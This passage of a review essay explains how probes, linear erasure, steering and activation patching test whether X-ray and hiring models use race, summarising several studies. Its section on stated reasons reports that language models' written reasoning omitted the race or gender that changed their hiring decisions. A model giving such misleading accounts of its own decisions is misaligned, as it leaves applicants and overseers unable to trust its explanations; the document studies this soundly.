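The photograph network had not been trained on any X-rays, yet the probe did as well on it as on the disease detector. The score of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that the disease detector learned anything about race from being trained to detect disease. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to recognise race as well as disease, its AUROC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than the probe's on the disease detector.

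Glocker and colleagues explain the result with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network computes two features, *x* and *y*, and uses *x* + *y* to tell blue from orange. If *x* − *y* happens to distinguish crosses from circles, a probe on the same two features will classify shapes perfectly, although shape has no effect on the network's answer about colour. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses a trait.

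### Encoded traits and unequal errors

Encoding is a concern largely because it may lead a network to make more mistakes about some groups than others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for this connection in 3,456 models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models differed in the diagnosis, the demographic trait studied, and the training method and settings. The researchers probed each model for demographics and compared how often it left sick patients undiagnosed in different groups, such as Black and White patients. Models that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in this error rate. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models that judged whether a patient had any disease.

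Some training methods closed the gaps at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to new settings. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The models that stayed fairest in new settings were often those that encoded demographics least.

These are correlations across models, and a training setting could affect both the encoding and the error gap without one causing the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode demographics without using them. The mix of patients in a test set can also produce a gap. Glocker and colleagues found that, among scans that showed a finding, the CheXpert model wrongly labelled 23% as clear for Black patients and 20% for White patients. The difference disappeared when they resampled the test set to balance race, age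 and rates of disease. However, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in White patients (78%).

Two studies from 2026 make the link between encoding and unequal errors look even weaker. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. Each model gives every X-ray a score and flags those above a threshold. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for one racial group than for another. False alarm rates did differ. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was typically 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition at one hospital and 6 at the other. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have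 more missed cases, as one would expect if some groups' scores were higher overall and the same threshold applied to everyone.

The gap in false alarms barely depended on what the underlying network had learned. The typical gap was 9.2 points for publicly available networks, 9.6 for networks trained on racially balanced data and 9.3 for a network with random weights. This counts against the idea that networks produce these gaps by learning to recognise race. Encoding could still play a role, because Glocker and colleagues found that even random weights preserve some information about race. Yang and colleagues also trained whole networks for diagnosis, and those might behave differently from simple classifiers built on frozen networks.

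Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, separately measured how well networks encode patient characteristics and how much diagnostic classifiers use them. They worked with 230,697 X-rays and six existing networks, four trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from another hospital. For each of 24 characteristics, they used a linear formula to predict the activations from that characteristic, subtracted the prediction, retrained the diagnostic classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

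| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded heart failure less strongly than race, but removing it did about twelve times as much damage. Removing race also barely changed the racial gap in diagnostic AUROC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of that gap may be noise. Lotfinia and colleagues, working with X-rays from the same hospital, found a typical gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance alone would produce 0.046. Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, it could make up for lost information with other features. The small damage from removing race therefore shows that a classifier can do without the linear trace of race, but it doesn't show that the original classifier didn't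 use it.

How strongly a network encodes race also depends on its developers' choices. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease detector on frontal X-rays only, with one image per patient and random rotations and flips, all of which earlier research had recommended for reducing bias. Their race probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64, and 0.62 on data from another hospital. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the second figure to 0.59 and barely worsened diagnosis. Other current networks encode race more strongly. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78 for race in three of them, and 0.89 to 1.00 for sex. On CheXpert, the same study found essentially no relationship between how strongly a network encodes a patient's demographics and how vulnerable that patient is to privacy leaks.

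### When a probe fails

Developers who cite a failed probe as proof that a model does not represent race are usually mistaken. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear probe could not read the trait at the layer where the researchers looked. The trait might be in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. After Kim and colleagues subtracted the linear trace of race from their activations, a small neural network could still identify race with an AUROC of 0.91.

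A probe's failure is more informative at the last layer, where many networks compute their output as a weighted sum of the activation. If the best possible linear probe there does no better than guessing, every weighted sum of the activation, including the network's own score, must have the same average for both groups. So if a screener of this kind gives different average scores by race, for whatever reason, the best linear probe for race at its last layer will do better than guessing.

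### What a probe can show about a decision

Any screener that interviews Black and White applicants at different rates encodes race to some extent in its decisions. Someone who saw only the decisions of screener A, B or C could guess "Black" for every rejection and "White" for every interview, and would correctly identify the race of 1,100 of the 2,000 applicants. It would be strange to conclude from this that all three screeners rejected people because of their race.

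So a rejected applicant who learns that a probe can read her race from the screener's activations has learned very little about why it rejected her. A finding supports an accusation only if the finding would be less likely if the accusation were false, and a probe for race would succeed equally well on A and B. It would probably succeed on almost any network that processes names or chest X-rays. A high score does not establish that anyone was wronged, unless encoding someone's race is wrong in itself, which is a separate question.

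Unequal errors can be serious even if race played no part in producing them. A patient whose group has more missed diagnoses can object to that without knowing anything about the network's activations. If the cause is a shared threshold, as Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest, one remedy would be to set a different threshold for each racial group. The hospital would then be using race openly in every diagnosis, perhaps for the first time, to make the errors more equal.

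Someone who objects to the grounds of a decision still needs to know whether the output would have changed if the information about race had been different or absent. A good probe is a starting point for finding out, because its weights identify a direction in the activations that researchers can then change.

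## Changing a trait inside the network to test whether it is used

Researchers alter the information about race in a screener's activations, run the rest of the network, and check whether the scores change. The methods differ in what they alter and in how well they meet Harding's condition that everything else stay the same.

### Erasing race from the screeners

Linear erasure starts with a set of activations and a race label for each one. From these, researchers work out a formula that alters any activation so that no linear probe can tell the groups apart, and then they compare the network's scores before and after. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this succeeds exactly when the groups have the same average activation. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), which applies the method to speech recognition, gives the formula that does this with the smallest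 change to the activations:

f(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

E[X] is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part. Applying it to an applicant's activation doesn't require that applicant's race label.

Suppose 90% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants have names that give *r* = 1, and *e* averages 5 for Black applicants and 6 for White ones. Within each group, *e* has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on the name. Researchers could set *r* to 0.5 for everyone, or use the formula to erase every linear trace of race from *e* and *r* together.

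| Screener | Original score | Score with *r* set to 0.5 | Score after full linear erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *e* − 2*r* | *e* − 1 | 0.68*e* + 0.85*r* + 0.34 |
| B | *e* | *e* | 0.88*e* + 1.10*r* + 0.13 |

Setting *r* to 0.5 gives the right result, but full erasure distorts both screeners' scores. Erasure has to give the two groups the same average *e*, and without race labels it does so mostly by raising *e* for applicants with *r* = 1 and lowering it for the rest. As a result, B, which had ignored names, now adds 1.1 points for a name that is more common among Black Americans, and A, which had subtracted 2 points for such a name, now adds 0.85.

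If a screener's score is a weighted sum, making the group averages equal always closes the gap in average scores, so a closed gap does not prove that the screener was using race.

The damage is worse with C. If its score depends on a single number, the only linear way to equalise the group averages is to give every applicant the same number, and so the same score. Researchers would learn nothing from that about whether C had been using race, class or education.

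### Steering and affine editing

Steering adds a multiple of a direction *u* to one applicant's activation *v*, giving *v*′ = *v* + α*u*. Researchers often find *u* by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They then vary α and measure how the output changes. In A, steering along *r* would show that the score falls as *r* rises, but it wouldn't close the gap, because adding the same amount to everyone's *r* lowers every score equally.

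To remove the differences along *u*, researchers can move everyone to the same point. Zeroing, also called ablation, subtracts the whole of *v*'s component along *u*. Affine editing moves that component to a chosen value *b*, usually the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* has length 1, and *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along it. Suppose one group averages +2 on the race direction and the other averages −1, so the midpoint is *b* = 0.5. An applicant at 1.8 is 1.3 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.3*u* and moves her to 0.5. For an applicant at −1.2, the edit adds 1.7*u*, which also gives 0.5. In both cases, the part of *v* perpendicular to *u* stays the same.

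Zeroing would put both applicants at 0, which makes little difference here, but if the groups averaged 12 and 9, 0 would be far from any value the later layers normally receive, while the midpoint of 10.5 would be ordinary. Karvonen and Marks chose affine editing partly because zeroing the race and gender directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Affine editing can still disturb a screener like B. If *u* runs exactly from one group's average to the other's, the edit makes those averages equal, which in B changes *e*.

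### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching uses two inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run the model on that sentence and store the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. In a hiring model, the two inputs could be the same résumé under two different names.

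Researchers can also swap only part of an activation. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the positions of the two activations along a direction *v* of length 1, patching from A into B gives

act_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds which part to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers start with a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as an applicant's race. For many pairs of inputs, they work out what the answer should be if only that variable took its value from the other input. They then keep the network's weights fixed and train a subspace (a set of directions) so that swapping its contents produces those answers as often as possible. Finally, they measure the share of swaps on new pairs that give the predicted answer.

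### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested whether interventions change what they are supposed to change. They trained separate "validation" probes, which played no part in the intervention, to measure how fully it transforms the target trait (completeness) and how little it affects other traits (selectivity).

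Their models had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The target trait was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other trait was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). With *d* for the distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 to 1, the measures for an intervention that flips the subject's number are:

completeness = 1 − *d*(probe's probabilities afterwards, the intended ones)

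selectivity = 1 − *d*(other trait's probabilities before, the same afterwards) / *m*

where *m* is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. Suppose an intervention should make the subject plural, and the probe then gives "plural" 90%. Completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 80% to 60%, the shift is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. For erasure, the intended result is an even split between singular and plural. Canby and colleagues combine the two measures into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.82 here. The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well by being perfectly selective.

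For all the methods tested, stronger interventions were more complete but less selective. The nonlinear methods lost the least selectivity. They train a small neural network as a probe and then adjust the activation until the probe's output flips. The table shows the best reliability of each kind of method in each model's final layer.

| Model | Linear erasure | Linear flip | Nonlinear flip |
|---|---|---|---|
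| BERT | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The nonlinear methods were also more reliable in earlier layers. The only exception was BERT, where the linear flip did better in the last three layers. More complete interventions tended to change the models' answers more. But the nonlinear methods had their largest effect at settings stronger than their most reliable ones, and selectivity had dropped sharply at those stronger settings. A researcher who looks only for the biggest effect may therefore choose an intervention that also damages other traits.

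The advantage of nonlinear methods may not hold for every model. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used the same measures and source of sentences with Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The linear flip scored 0.77 for reliability, against 0.42 and 0.47 for two nonlinear methods. Their own method, which uses no probe, scored 0.87. It pushes the activation in whichever direction makes the desired word more likely. This is a poor test of whether the model uses a trait, because the method changes the answer by design, though it may be a good way to edit a model.

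Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model uses a variable that it represents nonlinearly. The theorem about unrestricted mappings is also a problem for nonlinear methods. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that once researchers allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex those maps may be.

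### A race subspace in two language models

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) used DAS to look for representations of race in two small models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. The admissions prompt gave a university, an applicant's name, a grade average and the numbers of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters. The model answered yes or no. The hiring prompt gave a job, a name, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals. Nguyen and Tan drew the qualifications at random and used 100 names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White), without stating anyone's race.

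Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points. LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants, a gap of more than 25 points. These figures don't measure how biased the models usually are, because Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced a bias they could study. With other prompts, the models accepted everyone, rejected everyone or showed no bias.

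The BiasScore measures how much a model's decisions vary with race. For each set of qualifications, the model makes a decision under each of the four races, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The score is the average standard deviation of these four decisions, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never makes a difference and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore in admissions from 13.54 to 19.60, and several other fairness instructions led it to reject every applicant.

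For DAS, they paired each applicant *t* with a source applicant *s*. The target answer was the one that Gemma itself gave to *t*'s qualifications with *s*'s name. The intervention replaced part of *t*'s activation *H*(*t*) with the same part of *s*'s:

*H*(*t*)′ = *P*⊥*H*(*t*) + *P**H*(*s*)

*P* keeps the part of the activation in the candidate subspace, and *P*⊥ keeps the rest. The best results came at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word), just before Gemma answers. Swapping a subspace there gave the target answer for up to 85% of new pairs in admissions and 84% in hiring, compared with about 50% by guessing. The subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions.

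Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove Gemma's bias by replacing everyone's values in this subspace with the average across races, or by deleting the subspace. For comparison, they averaged the whole activation and deleted a random subspace of the same size.

| Intervention on Gemma | BiasScore, admissions | Change in acceptance rate | BiasScore, hiring | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
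| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average within race subspace | 5.75 | +5 points | 5.31 | +2 points |
| Delete race subspace | 2.60 | +8 points | 0 | Rejects everyone |
| Average whole activation | 11.94 | −1 point | 29.30 | −24 points |
| Delete random subspace | 0 | Rejects everyone | 0 | Rejects everyone |

Averaging within the race subspace cut Gemma's bias by 37–57% and barely changed how many people the model accepted. It also changed which groups did best in admissions, as the rate for Black applicants rose from 50% to 63% and the rate for White applicants fell from 62% to 58%. A model that rejects everyone has no racial gap, so the zeros in the table are not successes. Deleting nearly a quarter of the activation's dimensions can evidently break the model, regardless of which dimensions are deleted. With LLaMA, the researchers reduced bias by 32% in admissions but did not reduce it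 in hiring.

They also tested whether Gemma's admissions subspace worked on another task and with other prompts. Averaging within it reduced bias in the hiring task from 7.28 to 2.67, although deleting a random subspace also reduced it to 3.95. When they presented the same admissions details as a bulleted list, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less in every group. When the prompt stated each applicant's race, averaging within the subspace worked no better than averaging the whole activation. LLaMA's subspace transferred even less well.

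### Whether the subspace was race

Reformatting an application as a bulleted list doesn't change the applicant's race or what her name suggests about it. If the subspace had been Gemma's general representation of race, the new format should have made little difference.

The subspace may have held something narrower, such as "how much this name helps here", which depends partly on race. DAS was trained to reproduce the effect of changing a name on a yes-or-no answer to one kind of prompt. Names also carry information about sex, age and social class, and swapping two names can change all of these.

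Nguyen and Tan suggest that models may represent race differently in different settings. The subspace may also have carried race in the new format, with the intervention failing for another reason. Near-universal rejection looks more like damage than like the absence of race. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and computed race directions from simple synthetic prompts, and these directions did carry over to real résumés. They found the directions by comparing group averages instead of training them to change the answer, and they edited every layer and token position. Either difference, or the size of the models, might explain why their directions transferred better.

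The poor transfer counts against calling the subspace "Gemma's representation of race", but it doesn't show that Gemma has no such representation. On Harding's account, which defines representation relative to a task, the subspace could still represent race in the original admissions prompt. It would have a weaker claim on Yetman's account, where the test is reliable behaviour across many tasks. An applicant whom Gemma rejected because of her name has a complaint on either account. Changing the name in the prompt had already established the name's effect on the decision, and DAS added evidence about where in the network that effect occurs.

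### When the output changes

The output can change because the intervention damaged the network, as with the random subspaces, or because it changed a correlated trait, as with *e* in screener B. An intervention can also create an effect that the network never produces by itself. Suppose B has a third number, *d*, which is 0 for every real applicant, and its score is *e* − 4*d*, so everyone gets the same score as before. If we patch from an applicant with *r* = 1 into one with *r* = 0 and the same *e*, along the direction halfway between *r* and *d*, half of the difference in *r* is added to each of the two numbers. Both become 0.5 and the score falls by 2, which is the same as A's penalty, although B has never used *r* to score anyone.

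Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models, including one in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. In the example, researchers can catch the mistake by swapping *r* and *d* whole, because *r* then becomes 1, *d* stays at 0 and the score doesn't change.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every learned intervention. They trained DAS directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, swapping along a single direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole activation did. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Most of the excess came from training DAS to maximize its effect, and it largely disappeared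 when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole-activation swap instead.

Nguyen and Tan's results show a similar pattern. In admissions, averaging within the subspace cut the BiasScore by 7.8 points, while averaging the whole activation cut it by only 1.6. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not study this experiment, and their theorem does not cover quantities like the BiasScore. Still, the comparison is a reason not to take the larger effect as a sign that the subspace isolated race especially well.

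It is unclear how often interventions work through unnatural pathways. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including DAS, push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways never became active on ordinary test prompts. But when they were of a kind visible in individual units, 81–100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" ran mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, their test found signs of unnatural pathways in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task, but only when they barred DAS from using the directions most likely to be genuine. The test can miss pathways in which each unit stays within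 its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

A changed output is therefore good evidence that the network uses the trait when swapping the whole activation has a similar effect, random changes of the same size do not, and probe readings for other traits stay the same. Even then, the evidence applies only to the inputs and prompts that the researchers tested.

### When the output stays the same

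After linear erasure, later layers may still recover race from a nonlinear pattern, like the one that remained in Kim and colleagues' X-ray networks. The information may also exist in another layer or at another position in the text. When Nguyen and Tan averaged Gemma's whole activation at the last token in the admissions task, most of the bias remained, probably because later layers could still take the name and qualifications from earlier tokens. Makelov and colleagues also mention that normally inactive backup components may take over when researchers change the main one. Recording only a yes-or-no answer can also hide a real effect, because "yes" is still the more likely answer if an intervention lowers its probability from 90% to 60%.

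Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, paired the usual removal test with its opposite, deleting every dimension except those a probe had selected. Removal tests whether a network needs the selected dimensions, and the opposite test shows whether they are enough for the task. If a network does well in both, it probably holds the same information in more than one place.

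An unchanged output is most informative when the change is made close to the end of the network. If B computes its score directly from *e* and *r*, and changing *r* alone never changes the score, then no later layer could have recovered the information and no backup could have taken over. The same result ten layers earlier would show only that the score does not depend on that copy of the information.

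## What experiments on hiring models have found

Karvonen and Marks started editing activations because telling language models not to discriminate had proved unreliable. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and varied the names and pronouns so that each résumé appeared to come from a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man in turn. They then asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. When the prompt contained little else, the race gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four openly available models they tested.

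### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

The gaps grew when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, its office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points, and some individual combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

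The race gap depended on the prompt in ways that would have been hard to predict. It disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test the researchers used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The researchers also deleted the passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, since these might have explained the direction of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps also appeared when the prompt described Palantir and a job in Texas.

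Models produced a race gap even when résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and another set at General Motors, race gaps reached 7.6 points.

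A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks had computed their race direction from a separate set of synthetic prompts, in which names or explicit statements conveyed race, and neutralising that direction removed most of the college gap. If the models had been responding only to prestige, the edit should have made little difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the edit may also have removed information about the colleges themselves.

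### Stated reasons and the actual basis for a decision

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor. They looked only at conditions with a significant gap in interview rates, and found no such mention through a keyword search or a review by GPT-4o. They then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering, on the 63 résumés where changing the applicant's demographic details changed the decision. None of it acknowledged the applicant's race or gender.

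In one of these cases, the applicant had about 20 years of experience with military and government networks. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the applicant was named Todd Baker, it listed the government background among its reasons for rejecting him. Both race and gender differ between the two versions, so the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

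An accurate explanation of a decision can leave out a factor that determined it. Suppose screener A, which interviews applicants whose *e* − 2*r* is above 5, came with a program that wrote explanations. An applicant with *e* = 6 and *r* = 1 scores 4, and the program's explanation is that her employment record was too short. A longer record would have got her an interview. But someone with the same record and *r* = 0 scores 6 and gets one, and the explanation doesn't reveal the penalty that made the difference.

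Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without working through them. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can reach a decision first and then produce a plausible justification.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that wrote out their reasoning on the same set of résumés. One language model proposed traits that might affect decisions and, for each trait, others produced pairs of applications that differed in it. The researchers recorded an "unverbalized bias" if the trait significantly changed the acceptance rate and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They found unverbalized biases in favour of women in five models and in favour of Black-sounding names in five. The effects were 3 to 5 percentage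 points, smaller than most of those Karvonen and Marks had found.

Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions it cited demographics as a point in an applicant's favour, and in loan decisions it noted them and called them irrelevant. Such a disclaimer is not good evidence that race had no effect, since it comes from the same process that produces the omissions. Because of the 30% threshold, some of the biases counted as unverbalized do appear in the reasoning some of the time. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited a trait agreed with human annotators in only 84% of a sample.

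Paired applications are enough to expose this kind of gap. Internal evidence might show what the model was computing when its written reasoning left out race. Karvonen and Marks found features related to race and gender about 70% of the way through the network, even when the written reasoning mentioned neither. They treat the result as exploratory because they studied few models and could have done the analysis in many ways.

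### What the edit cost

Affine editing moves activations to the midpoint between two groups along the race and gender directions. It reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the editing damaged the models' general ability using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and also recorded how many applicants each model accepted.

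| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Interview rate in realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, the average interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

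Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equal groups by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one would raise the average by at most 6 points. Closing a gender gap at the same time could add a few more. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also raised everyone's chance of an interview. An employer using the edited Gemma would interview a quarter more people, while one using the edited Mistral would interview about a sixth fewer. An applicant of any race whom the edited Mistral rejects might have got an interview with the original model.

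The study covered two racial groups, two genders and one field of work, and its prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. To separate the effects of these two stages, Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 20 post-trained models and nine that had not been post-trained in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They generated candidates for 177 occupations from US labour statistics, and each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés with different qualifications. The researchers then used a regression to separate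 the weight each model gave to gender, race and disability from the weight it gave to education, experience, grades and skills.

The post-trained models selected female candidates 13% more often than otherwise identical male ones, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often. These figures are ratios, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage-point gaps in the other studies. They mean that, between two equally qualified candidates, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53 times in 100, and a Black candidate over a White one about 52 times in 100. In a meta-analysis of experiments on human employers, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

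Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their earlier versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the earlier versions had chosen almost at random, and post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Dividing each demographic effect by the effect of one more year of education gives different results.

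| Trait | Change in odds of selection, before and after | Equivalent years of education, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +3% → +13% | +1.2 → +1.3 |
| Black | +2% → +10% | +0.9 → +1.0 |
| Disabled | −3% → −8% | −1.6 → −0.9 |

Post-training made disabled candidates lose more often. But the disability penalty shrank by almost half relative to qualifications, and it also shrank relative to experience, grades and skills. The finding that post-training "amplifies" these effects is therefore right about who gets chosen, but for disability it would be misleading to conclude that models learned to give the trait more weight relative to merit.

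The internal part of the study used Olmo-3-32B, a model with public training data. Wang and colleagues took pairs of résumés in which both candidates were White, male and not disabled, and changed one label on the first résumé. At each layer, they measured how far this moved the activation towards choosing the first candidate. They subtracted the result for the pre-trained version from the result for the post-trained one. In the early layers, the difference was close to zero for all three traits. By the final layer, it was +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, it was +0.184 for race, +0.094 for gender and +0.049 for disability.

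Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift in how the model encodes disability. They measured how far the label pushes the activations towards one answer, not how easily a probe could read disability from them. Near the end of the network, that push is almost the same as the answer, so the figures for the final layers add little to the outcome audit. The new finding is that the push differs between traits in the deeper layers. The researchers did not alter any activations, so they did not test whether those layers cause the difference in treatment.

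The training data may explain why disabled people fare worst. In the safety portion of Olmo's post-training examples, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34% rarer than such content for gender groups, and 40% rarer than for racial groups. The researchers didn't test this explanation by retraining a model on more balanced data.

### Internal bias without visible bias

A network might compute a lower estimate of competence for one group even when its decisions come out equal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such cases in three small models. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and over sentences typical of a novice, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *x*. A text's expertise score is the position of its last token's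 activation, *h*, along that direction:

expertise score = *h* · *x* / |*x*|

They then gave the models the same 111 résumés that Karvonen and Marks used and steered the activations along *x*. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model chose to hire.

| Model | Steered away from expertise | No steering | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
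| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring decisions, but it is less clear that ordinary decisions depend on it. In Llama-3-8B, the applicants the model rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

In their abstract, Fuentes and Mueller make the stronger claim that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence a model's representation of expertise even where its behaviour shows no disparity. Part of the evidence comes from a different task, in which users asked work-related questions and described themselves, for example as a woman or as having a low income. Fuentes and Mueller compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers. Scores seemed to vary by race in some models. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, they were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian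 users. But Fuentes and Mueller write in the caption to the figure plotting both measures that they observed no significant differences by gender or race. They do report differences within particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, several traits and three models, some of those would probably arise by chance. Income had a clearer effect on the scores, but it also changed the reading level of the answers, so this bias was visible in the models' behaviour.

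The hiring results are weaker still. Fuentes and Mueller conclude in the main text that internal signals differ between demographic groups although hiring rates do not, but in the appendix they report no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores. The largest racial difference was in Gemma-2-9B, where Black applicants averaged about 16.0 and White applicants about 15.4 on a second direction built specifically for hiring.

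The results do not show that the models treated everyone equally, either. With 111 résumés per group, the hiring rates for Gemma-2-2B were uncertain by about 9 points in either direction, which could hide a gap as large as many that Karvonen and Marks found. The prompts were also simple and lacked the company details that had brought out the gaps in the earlier study.

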